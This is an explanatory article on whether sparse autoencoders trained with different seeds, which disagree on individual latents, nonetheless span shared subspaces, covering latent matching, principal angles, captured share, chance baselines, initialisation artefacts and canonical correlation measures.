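# Whether sparse autoencoders that disagree on individual latents agree on the subspaces they span

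## Why two training runs can disagree on latents, and what remains to be asked

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one. At each layer, a language model represents every token of text (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few arrows whose directions come from a large, fixed set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, hope that each direction in the set stands for something a person can name, such as percentage signs or legal citations. Single neurons rarely stand for just one such thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic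 citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

If a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations and changes only the seed, the random number that fixes its initial weights, many of the directions learned in one run have no close counterpart in the other. Comparing directions one at a time cannot show whether the two autoencoders represent different things in the model or the same things along different axes.

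### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The unit of a sparse autoencoder is the latent. Each latent i has an encoder row wᵢ, a bias βᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ of length one. For an activation x, the latent's activation value is

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + βᵢ),

where b is a vector common to all latents. The dot product is large when the activation points along the encoder row, the bias sets how large it has to be, and the function max(0, ·), or ReLU, turns everything below that level into zero. The encoder row therefore decides when the latent fires. The decoder then adds up

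x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

which is the reconstruction of x. Each term zᵢdᵢ is one latent's contribution, and the full set of decoder directions from one training run is that run's dictionary.

Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most activation values at zero. There are two common ways to enforce the zeros. Bricken's team and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the older one, which minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activation values times a constant λ, so a latent stays active only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by lengthening them and scaling down the activation values, with no change to the reconstruction.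 The penalty also pulls useful activation values towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this bias with the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest activation values on each input and sets the rest to zero. This leaves the reconstruction error as the main training objective and lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly. Gao's team used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

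Dictionaries are this large because networks are thought to store more features than they have dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably keeps track of far more than 512 properties of text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small trained networks can store features this way, and named the arrangement superposition. The directions then have to overlap, so reading off one feature also picks up traces of others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a nonlinear decoder can suppress this interference when each feature is rarely present. A dictionary meant to recover such features needs more directions than the space has dimensions, and Bricken's team used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions for a layer of 512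 neurons.

Having more directions than dimensions also makes reproducibility doubtful. If a dictionary had exactly as many independent directions as dimensions, there would be only one way to write an activation as a weighted sum of them. A sparse autoencoder has many times more, so there are infinitely many ways, and only the sparsity requirement favours some over others. Training has to find the directions as well as the weights, using gradient descent from a random start on a nonconvex loss surface with many local minima. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) give this nonconvexity as the mathematical reason that different seeds can produce different dictionaries.

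### Matching latents across runs

Latents have no natural order, since shuffling them leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged. Latent 17 of one run therefore has no special relation to latent 17 of another, and any comparison has to begin by pairing latents by similarity. The usual measure is the decoder cosine, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, which is one when they point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

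The simplest procedure pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents may share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine, but it takes a lot of computation. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported in a blog post that matching two dictionaries of 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The choice of procedure seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared latents either way, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two procedures select nearly the same set of matched latents (the overlap of the sets, divided by their union, was 0.978).

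Matching always gives a latent a partner, even if the match is poor, so researchers add a threshold, most often a cosine of 0.7, and call a latent unmatched if it has no partner above it. The number comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), in which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes. They inserted latents from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, one at a time, into a dictionary of 768 and measured the reconstruction error. Latents whose highest cosine with any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to lower the error, which suggests that they added something new, while latents above 0.7 tended to raise it by duplicating what was already there. The threshold is not universal, and the same researchers chose 0.4 for Gemma Scope, an open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. EleutherAI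 kept 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents for which matching on encoder rows and matching on decoder directions give different partners. The threshold is geometrically lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, at which only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

Published percentages also depend on what the authors count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) lists three scores for the same pair of dictionaries: the average nearest cosine, the fraction of latents whose nearest cosine exceeds 0.7, and a stricter count of latents for which encoder and decoder matching give the same partner, with both cosines above 0.7. Reconstruction quality cannot replace these scores. According to *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, short training runs can look converged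 by reconstruction error while the similarity of their decoder directions stays within 1.5% of that of random dictionaries.

A high decoder cosine also does not guarantee that two latents function the same way, because it does not measure when they fire. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, built an extreme case with dictionaries for image-processing networks. Li copied an autoencoder, kept every decoder direction and redistributed the encoder rows among the latents. Every latent then had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of exactly one, but removing the counterpart never had the same effect on the network's output as removing the original.

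### Paulo and Belrose's experiment

Early reports suggested that the seed matters little. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) described their training runs as robust to the seed. Shi and colleagues recount a control in which Leask's team found that 94% of the latents in one dictionary of 3,072 had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 in a second run.

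Paulo and Belrose then tested much larger TopK dictionaries. Their main pair had 32,768 latents each and reconstructed the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, an open language model. Both runs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. Under the strict count, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree and both cosines to be at least 0.7, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. The share was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tried. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a later paper, also holds data, order and settings fixed, for dictionaries of 8,192 latents on 512 dimensions.

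The cosine similarities between matched latents had two peaks, because many latents reappeared nearly intact in the other run and many others did not reappear. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. The two peaks are evidence against the idea that every latent changes slightly between runs and the threshold merely splits a single group.

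The share of a run's latents with no counterpart in any other run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine seeds it was still about 35%, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. That floor is an extrapolation from nine runs, but it gives little reason to expect that a few more would resolve the disagreement.

The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as k increased, and it rose with longer training, so part of the disagreement may be due to unfinished training. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose suspect this is because TopK selects latents abruptly, so a tiny change in the input can swap one active latent for another. These trends explain much of the gap between their result and the earlier 94%, which came from a small ReLU dictionary and a more lenient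 count.

In their 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unmatched latents, which they called "orphans", are interpretable. They had a language model write an explanation of each latent from text on which the latent fires, then use the explanation to tell such text from other text. The average score was 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those in only one run also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its assigned partner, at a similarity of 0.10, had a vague explanation about characters embedded in longer words and scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose picked such pairs for their contrast, so these examples don't show how common the phenomenon is.

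However, an unmatched latent being easy to describe does not show that the other run missed something. Shi and colleagues cite a control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on autoencoders whose encoder or decoder weights stayed at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### What an unmatched latent could be

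The open question, according to Gerasimov and colleagues, is whether a latent fails to reappear because its direction is absent from the other dictionary or because the other run has learned a different basis for the same region of the activation space. The runs may also differ in how finely their latents divide that region, which is easy to confuse with a change of basis.

Stating these precisely requires two terms, span and subspace. The span of two arrows that start at the same point is every point one can reach by stretching, shrinking or reversing each arrow and adding the results. If the arrows lie along different lines on a tabletop that extends forever, their span is the whole tabletop but nothing above or below it. A subspace is a flat set like this that passes through the starting point, such as a line, a plane or something with more dimensions. Any other two arrows on the tabletop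 that start at the same point and lie along different lines have the same span.

Absence means that a latent in one run points outside the subspace spanned by any related latents in the other. If most unmatched latents were like this, each run would capture only part of what the model represents, and researchers would have to pool many runs to approach a full list.

When two runs differ by a rotation, they cover the same subspace with different axes. The decoder cosine can miss this entirely. If one run learns four perpendicular axes, the other might learn four perpendicular directions that each mix all four axes in equal amounts with varying signs. Every direction in the second run then has a cosine of plus or minus 0.5 with every axis in the first, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same four-dimensional subspace. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026),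 in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, expect something similar for concepts such as the days of the week, which a model lays out along a curve and which several sets of directions can cover equally well. If rotation were the rule, the subspace would be reproducible, but the individual directions within it would depend on the random seed.

In a split, one dictionary divides the same material more finely than another. Bricken's team found a latent for base64 text, a way of encoding data as characters, that was replaced in a larger dictionary by three narrower latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Dictionaries can also differ in whether they combine categories. In an example from Leask and colleagues, one dictionary has three latents for colours and three for shapes, and represents a blue square with two of them, while another has nine latents for the combinations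 and uses only one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, a "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each and just passes the usual threshold. Adding a third attribute, such as size, lowers the cosine to 0.58, which leaves the latent unmatched. Leask's team compared dictionaries of different sizes, but two runs of equal size can also distribute their latents unevenly, with finer divisions in one region and coarser divisions in another. If unmatched latents were mostly splits, the two runs would cover the same subject matter, but the boundaries of any one latent's meaning would depend on the seed.

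Absence, rotation and splitting can all produce the same low cosine. Comparing spans can in principle separate absence from the other two, but it can't distinguish a rotation from a split, because the nine colour-and-shape directions lie within the span of the original six. Distinguishing those also requires looking at when the latents fire. Comparing the spans of whole dictionaries is uninformative, because tens of thousands of directions in a space of a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions will ordinarily span all of it, whatever the seed. A meaningful test has to compare smaller groups of directions and check whether their spans agree more closely than expected by chance.

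## Measuring whether two groups of decoder directions share a subspace

To compare two runs, the researcher chooses a group of latents in each and scales every decoder direction to length one, so that long directions don't count for more than short ones. The researcher then finds perpendicular axes for each group's span and measures the angles between the two sets of axes.

### Finding the span of a group

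If a group has m latents in an activation space of d dimensions, its decoder directions form the columns of a matrix X with d rows and m columns. The singular value decomposition, a standard routine in linear algebra, factors this matrix as

X = QΣUᵀ.

The columns of Q are perpendicular axes of length one. The diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and σₖ² is the total squared length that the m directions have along axis k. The axes with a singular value above zero span the same subspace as the original directions. Rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny numbers, so a cutoff is needed. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), who study a protein structure prediction model in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, keep every axis with a singular value above 10⁻⁸. Gerasimov and colleagues keep only the first r axes, which account for at least as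 much of the group's squared length as any other r axes could.

A very low cutoff has the drawback that an axis along which the group barely extends counts as a full dimension. Effective rank is a smoother count. It turns the singular values into shares that add up to one and takes the exponential of their entropy:

pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

Four perpendicular directions have four equal singular values and an effective rank of 4. Two directions with a cosine of 0.98 technically span a plane, but their effective rank is only about 1.4. Larger groups tend to have a higher effective rank because they contain more directions, so Gerasimov's team cut all groups down to the same number of latents before comparing them, and averaged over 50 random selections. Effective rank measures how much room a group takes up, which is essential for judging whether agreement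 between two groups is surprising. It doesn't depend on where the directions point, so two groups can have the same effective rank and lie in perpendicular subspaces.

### Principal angles, overlap and captured share

Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. *Foundations of a Multi-way Spectral Clustering Framework for Hybrid Linear Modeling* (2008) gives the usual definition. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. In practice, no search is needed. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal bases for the subspaces spanned by the two groups, the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the principal angles. *Blade Products and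 the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) credits this method to Björck and Golub. The number of angles equal to zero is the number of dimensions the subspaces share.

Subspace overlap condenses the list into one number, the mean squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θᵣ) / r,

where r is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The sum in brackets also equals the sum of the squared entries of Q_AᵀQ_B, which makes it easy to compute. The score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when they coincide or when the smaller lies inside the larger. It stays the same if one replaces a group's directions by any others with the same span. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) uses the formula for this reason, to compare fine-tuned models whose weights admit many equivalent descriptions. There is also a precedent for comparing seeds this way: *LoRA* (2021), the paper that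 introduced that style of fine-tuning, plots a normalised subspace similarity between two runs with different random seeds.

Averaging loses information about the individual angles. An overlap of 0.5 between two eight-dimensional subspaces can mean that they share four dimensions exactly and are perpendicular in the other four, or that all eight angles are 45 degrees. Only the first case would support the claim that the runs found a common subspace, so the individual angles are worth reporting. *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces* (2019) criticizes authors for often presenting a single angle between subspaces without explaining its shortcomings.

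Overlap also gives every axis equal weight, however few latents point along it. Captured share uses the directions themselves:

captured share of B in A = ‖P_A X_B‖² / ‖X_B‖², with P_A = Q_AQ_Aᵀ.

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and multiplying by P_A removes the part of a direction that lies outside A's subspace. Since every direction has length one, the captured share is the average squared length that remains across the latents of run B. Gerasimov and colleagues apply this measure to the first r axes of one run and the directions of another. The result depends heavily on r, because it reaches 1 for any two runs once r equals d. It also has a ceiling, the share of run B's directions that run B's own first r axes capture, since no r-dimensional subspace can capture more. So a captured share of 0.5 is excellent if the ceiling is 0.52 but mediocre if the ceiling is 0.95.

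*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of how far the two measures can diverge. In it, all activations lie along one line, with direction v. The first dictionary represents v as the sum of two latents and has no latent along v itself. Each of the two is 60 degrees from v, with one leaning towards a perpendicular direction u and the other towards its reverse. (Reversed copies of both handle negative activations.) The second dictionary does the same with another perpendicular direction, u′. Both reconstruct the data perfectly, and both spans contain v, yet no cosine between a latent of one and a latent of the other exceeds 0.25. The spans are two planes that meet along v, so the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and the overlap is 0.5. The captured share is only 0.25, because most of each latent's length points along u or u′. The zero angle correctly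 corresponds to v, the one direction the data required both runs to represent. If the latents are at steeper angles to v, the highest cosine can be arbitrarily small, so no matching threshold would always detect this agreement.

### A rotation and a split, worked through

The earlier example of a rotation can be written out in full. Run A has four latents along perpendicular axes a₁ to a₄, and run B has

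b₁ = ½(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)

b₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)

b₃ = ½(a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄)

b₄ = ½(a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄).

Both groups already consist of perpendicular unit vectors, so the entries of Q_AᵀQ_B are the sixteen cosines between the runs, each 0.5 or −0.5. Their squares sum to 16 × ¼ = 4, and dividing by r = 4 gives an overlap of 1. The captured share is 1 in both directions, and both groups have an effective rank of 4. The runs therefore agree completely on every span measure, even though matching finds no shared latents.

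In the second example, run B has three perpendicular latents c₁, c₂ and c₃, and run A has a single latent that covers all of them,

p = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / √3.

The cosine between p and each of its children is 1/√3, or 0.577, which is again below 0.7. Since p is a weighted sum of the children, it lies in their span, so the captured share of run A in run B is 1. In the other direction, p captures a squared length of (1/√3)² = 1/3 from each child, so the captured share of run B in run A is 1/3. The overlap, however, is 1, because the smaller subspace is a line and the only principal angle is therefore zero.

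The overlap is therefore the same for the split and the rotation, but the captured shares are 1 and 1/3 for the split and 1 and 1 for the rotation. When the directions within each group are perpendicular, the two captured shares are the sum of the squared cosines divided by the dimension of A and the same sum divided by the dimension of B. Overlap is that sum divided by the smaller dimension, so it always equals the larger share. Mandolesi (2023), in *Asymmetric Geometry of Total Grassmannians*, argues that any symmetric distance between subspaces of different dimension will have problems like this, because a plane can contain a line but not vice versa. Mandolesi proposes a distance that depends on the order of the subspaces and measures how far the first is from lying inside the second.

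Unequal shares suggest a split, but an incomplete group is another common cause. If the researcher had included only b₁ and b₂ from the rotated run, the shares would have been 1 and ½, which looks like a split. Adding more latents to the smaller group can distinguish the two causes. In a rotation, the lower share rises to 1 once b₃ and b₄ are added, but in a split, run A has no more latents to add.

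Some splits also leave almost no asymmetry. In the colour-and-shape example from Leask and colleagues, if the six separate latents are perpendicular and each of the nine combined latents is an equal mixture of one colour and one shape, the nine span only five dimensions, all within the span of the six. (The missing dimension is the difference between the sum of the colours and the sum of the shapes.) The captured shares are then 1 and 5/6, which a researcher working with noisy directions could easily mistake for a rotation. The asymmetry is informative when one latent corresponds to several independent ones, but not when two sets of latents divide the same few dimensions in different ways.

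### How much agreement to expect by chance

A whole dictionary ordinarily spans the entire activation space, so any two dictionaries have an overlap of 1 and captured shares of 1, even if one consists of random numbers. Restricting the comparison to unmatched latents may not help, because a few hundred of them can already span most of the space.

A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures, on average, r/d of the squared length of any unit vector u. To see why, extend u to an orthonormal basis. The squared lengths of the d basis vectors' projections onto the subspace always sum to r. Since a random subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, each projection has the same expected squared length, r/d. Captured share is an average of such squared lengths, so its chance level is r/d. The same holds for overlap, with r as the dimension of the larger subspace if the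 two differ. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves the result for subspaces of equal dimension and confirms it by simulation in 2,048 dimensions.

For a group of eight latents in the 384 dimensions of Boltz-1, the chance level is 8/384, or 0.02. For a group that spans 500 of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, it is 500/768, or 0.65. Two 500-dimensional subspaces of that space must share at least 500 + 500 − 768 = 232 dimensions, so at least 232 of the principal angles are zero and the overlap cannot fall below 0.46. Groups of about this size occur in practice, since the unstable groups that Gerasimov and colleagues studied have an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, an overlap of 0.7 becomes 0.69 for the eight-dimensional groups and 0.14 for the 500-dimensional ones.

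The value r/d is an average, and the values for individual pairs of random subspaces vary around it, so a significance test needs the whole distribution. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) tests whether a subspace reappears in a validation run by measuring the angles between a fixed subspace and many random directions. It counts a principal angle as evidence of reproducibility if it is smaller than nearly all of these. That bound is too lenient for large subspaces, because principal angles are found by searching for the closest pairs of directions, whereas the bound uses directions drawn at random. Two random 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would have at least 232 principal angles small enough to pass. Comparing the real principal angles with those between random subspaces of the same dimensions avoids this problem.

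### Stricter comparisons

An overlap far above the chance level of r/d may still mean little. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional activation space, each computed from a different subject area such as medicine or finance. The chance level is 4/5120, or 0.00078. Subspaces for the model's persona have an average overlap of 0.513, about 657 times chance, but those for writing style reach 0.801 and those for topic 0.455, so a score hundreds of times above chance is not specific to persona. A language model's activations are far from evenly spread, and almost any two subspaces computed from them in a similar way will overlap more than random ones.

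For sparse autoencoders, this unevenness is the first explanation to rule out. Both runs learn to reconstruct the same activations, which vary much more along some directions than others. Two groups of latents could overlap only because both favour the high-variance directions. To test this, we can compute the leading principal components of the activations, the perpendicular axes along which they vary most, and measure how much of run B's group the first r of them capture. Suppose that r axes from run A's unmatched latents capture 60% of run B's unmatched directions. If the first r principal components capture 58%, the high-variance directions account for nearly all of the agreement.

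Run A's matched latents provide another comparison. They have close counterparts in run B, so most of their subspace is reproducible almost by definition. If that subspace captures run B's unmatched directions as well as run A's unmatched latents do, then the two runs' unmatched latents do not share a separate subspace of their own. They may still lie in a reproducible subspace, but it would be wrong to conclude that they are versions of each other.

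Comparing the unmatched group with an equal number of latents drawn at random from run A tests whether the result has anything to do with being unmatched. Ideally, the random latents should also fire about as often as the unmatched ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so an unrestricted random sample would differ from the unmatched group in frequency as well as in stability. Every comparison must use the same r on both sides and should be repeated over a range of r. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), which applies the overlap formula to subspaces for different model behaviours, reports that the size of the overlaps changes with the number of dimensions kept, although their order stays the same.

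A dictionary with random decoder directions lets the researcher account for their own selection of latents. Suppose a researcher takes an unmatched latent in run A, picks the eight latents in run B whose directions are nearest, and measures how much of the first latent their span captures. The formula r/d gives a chance level of 8/768, or about 0.01, but the eight are the best of perhaps 32,768 candidates. If all of the directions were random, each of the eight would have a cosine of about 0.13 to 0.15 with the target, and together they would capture about 13% of its squared length, more than ten times the nominal chance level. Running the whole procedure on random decoders, including the selection, gives the right baseline.

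*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports every stability score next to the score that random dictionaries obtain on the same metric. Each metric needs its own baseline because chance levels differ so much between metrics. The paper also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Five runs yield ten pairs, and each run appears in four of them, so one unusual run affects four of the ten scores, and error bars that assume independence would be too narrow. Longer training raised the agreement between decoders, but measures of activation and function lagged behind. A subspace score well above its baseline would therefore still leave open whether the latents in the two groups serve the same function.

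Random decoders also can't show whether the agreement comes from anything the language model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this for individual latents by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the fraction of stable latents fell sharply. The same control would be useful for subspaces, since the architecture and text statistics alone could confine activations to a common region.

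### Runs that start from the same place

All of this assumes that the two runs are independent. That assumption can easily fail, as a well-known attempt to make sparse autoencoders more stable shows. In 2025 Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders, which cluster the activations and require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres. A relaxed version permits small deviations. Dictionaries from different runs agreed much better than usual, and the researchers attributed this to the constraint.

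Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the agreement to the starting point. The runs used the same cluster centres, and each decoder direction began at one of them, so the dictionaries were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung removed the constraint but kept the starting point, and separately gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same starting point. They tested both on an image model, DINOv2, and on Pythia 160M. In the table, distance is one minus the average cosine under the best one-to-one matching, so lower values mean closer agreement. R² measures reconstruction quality.

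| Autoencoder | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | R², Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal without the constraint, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The last two rows are identical because removing the constraint turns the archetypal model into an ordinary one. The constraint made the dictionaries agree less and reconstruct worse. The shared start accounted for the improvement, so the reported stability was not evidence for the constraint. In a separate experiment on Pythia, distance was measured from each latent to its nearest neighbour. Archetypal runs with random starting points began at about 0.88 and were still at 0.35 after 50 million tokens, whereas ordinary TopK runs reached 0.17. The tests cover one set of hyperparameters,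 a single class of images and one layer of a small language model, so the constraint might do better elsewhere.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that start apart move together. Only stabilisation indicates that the data determine the result. This matters just as much for subspaces, because two dictionaries with identical initial weights start with identical spans for any group of latents. A researcher should measure the overlap at both the first and last training steps, and attribute only the increase to the data. Identical initialisation is not a concern for the runs of Paulo and Belrose or of Gerasimov's team, which start from different weights.

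Brzozowski and Chung identify a second artefact, which affects span measures even more than cosines. A language model's activations usually have a large average, so the cluster centres all point partly in the same direction. On Pythia, the mean cosine between two centres was 0.362, and subtracting the average activation from the data reduced it to 0.002. When directions have a mean cosine of 0.362, the axis along their average captures at least 36% of their squared length, compared with a chance level of 1/768. Two dictionaries of such directions would therefore show a large captured share at r = 1 merely because both contain the average activation. Centring the activations before training removes the problem.

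### Choosing the group

The result also depends on which latents go into the group, and different choices answer different questions.

Comparing all unmatched latents together tests whether the unstable part of the dictionary as a whole occupies the same region in both runs. Gerasimov and colleagues do this with a stricter definition of the group. They train 96 runs and call a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other runs, so that one unlucky comparison does not decide its status. The test is sensible, but a positive result describes hundreds or thousands of latents together, and a particular latent could point largely outside the common region without affecting the average much. The group's size also makes the chance level of overlap high, so the evidence depends mostly on the stricter comparisons.

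Subspaces can also be compared around a single latent by grouping the latents that fire with it. Jedryszek and Crook measure how strongly a target latent in one run responds to each of 196,175 amino-acid positions in a set of proteins. In every run, they then collect up to eight latents whose responses correlate most strongly with the target's, with a minimum correlation of 0.15, and compare the spans of these groups. Since all runs receive the same inputs, decoder directions don't need to be matched first. The comparison tests whether whatever the target latent responds to has the same subspace in each run. Each group spans at most eight of 384 dimensions, so the chance level is negligible.

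Small groups, by contrast, can miss part of a shared subspace. Jedryszek and Crook checked their measure on cases with a known answer. A rotated copy of a plane scored 1.00, as it should, and so did real decoder directions after a rotation within their span. But for latents that detect a single type of amino acid and recur reliably across runs, the overlap was 0.85 with groups based on decoder cosine and only 0.36 with groups based on firing. The realistic ceiling for the firing-based test is therefore far below 1, and a low score may reflect the grouping rather than a lack of shared subspace. Jedryszek and Crook did not vary the group size or the minimum correlation, and they limit their conclusions to the grouping they tested.

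Splits are a particular problem for this method because the narrow latents they produce fire on different inputs and so need not correlate with each other. A search that starts from the broad parent latent can find all of its children in the other run, but one that starts from a child may find the parent and none of the siblings. Searching from each run in turn is therefore worthwhile. More elaborate methods, such as fitting an Ising model to joint firing patterns, can link latents that exclude each other as well as those that fire together.

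Clustering the decoder directions by cosine similarity tests whether the same groups of similar directions appear in both runs. It requires no activations, but it fails on the rotation example above because the four latents in each run are perpendicular, so no cosine-based method would put them in one cluster. Pooling the directions of both runs before clustering inflates the overlap, since the members of each cluster are close to each other by construction. Clustering each run separately avoids this, but pairing each cluster with its best match in the other run is again a selection, so a fair baseline requires putting random dictionaries through the same pairing.

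## Comparing latent activations by canonical correlation

The span measures don't account for when a latent fires. If one run has a single latent for punctuation and the other has separate latents for commas, full stops and brackets, the punctuation latent should be active whenever any of the other three is, regardless of their decoder directions. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a method for finding such relations between groups of latents using only their activation values on a common set of tokens.

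### How canonical correlation works

Suppose we run both autoencoders on the same n tokens. Run A's activation values form a matrix Z_A with one row per token and one column per latent, and run B's form Z_B. After subtracting each column's mean, CCA looks for weights w and s that make a weighted sum of run A's latents correlate as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of run B's:

ρ₁ = max corr(Z_A w, Z_B s).

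This is the first canonical correlation. The second is the highest correlation between weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the pair already found, and so on until the smaller group has no dimensions left. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show how to get all of them at once. If Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices within each group and Σ_AB is the covariance matrix between the groups, the canonical correlations are the singular values of

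Σ_A^(−1/2) Σ_AB Σ_B^(−1/2).

The outer factors turn each group into uncorrelated variables with a variance of one, so only the relation between the groups remains.

The earlier example of a split has an equivalent for activations. If a latent's activation is always the sum of the activations of three uncorrelated latents with equal variance in the other run, its correlation with each of them is only 0.58, but its canonical correlation with the group is 1.

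A latent's activations on n tokens form a vector with n entries. The canonical correlations between two groups of latents are the cosines of the principal angles between the spans of their activation vectors. The mean squared canonical correlation is therefore the earlier subspace overlap measure, computed from activations instead of decoder directions.

### SVCCA, projection weighting and kernel alignment

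Like subspace overlap, CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation of either group, such as a rotation or a rescaling of individual latents. A weighted sum that barely varies therefore counts as much as one that accounts for most of the activity.

Singular vector CCA, introduced in *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), therefore first applies a singular value decomposition to each group, keeps enough axes to explain 99% of its variance, and then averages the canonical correlations between the retained axes. Morcos and colleagues argued that a plain average still gives noise too much weight. They found that many canonical correlations between a layer during training and the same layer at the end kept changing long after the network's accuracy had settled. Their projection-weighted CCA gives each canonical correlation a weight proportional to how much of the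 original activity its weighted sum accounts for. In a synthetic test with a known shared part, the plain average fell as they added unshared dimensions, while the projection-weighted average stayed nearly constant. Because the weights come from only one of the two groups, swapping the groups can change the score.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) drops the search for optimal weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. The linear version is

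CKA = ‖Z_BᵀZ_A‖² / (‖Z_AᵀZ_A‖ ‖Z_BᵀZ_B‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It asks whether tokens that are similar according to one group are also similar according to the other, and directions with high variance dominate the answer. The standard estimate comes out too high on small samples, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an unbiased version that is close to zero when there is no more agreement than expected by chance.

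Kornblith's team tested the measures on ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another network was the one at the same depth. A random guess would be right roughly 10% of the time.

| Measure | Transformations that leave the score unchanged | Correct layer found |
|---|---|---|
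| CCA (mean squared correlation) | All invertible linear transformations | 10.6% |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | Rotations and uniform scaling; others only if the retained axes span the same subspace | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Uniform scaling | 11.1% |
| Linear CKA | Rotations and uniform scaling | 99.3% |

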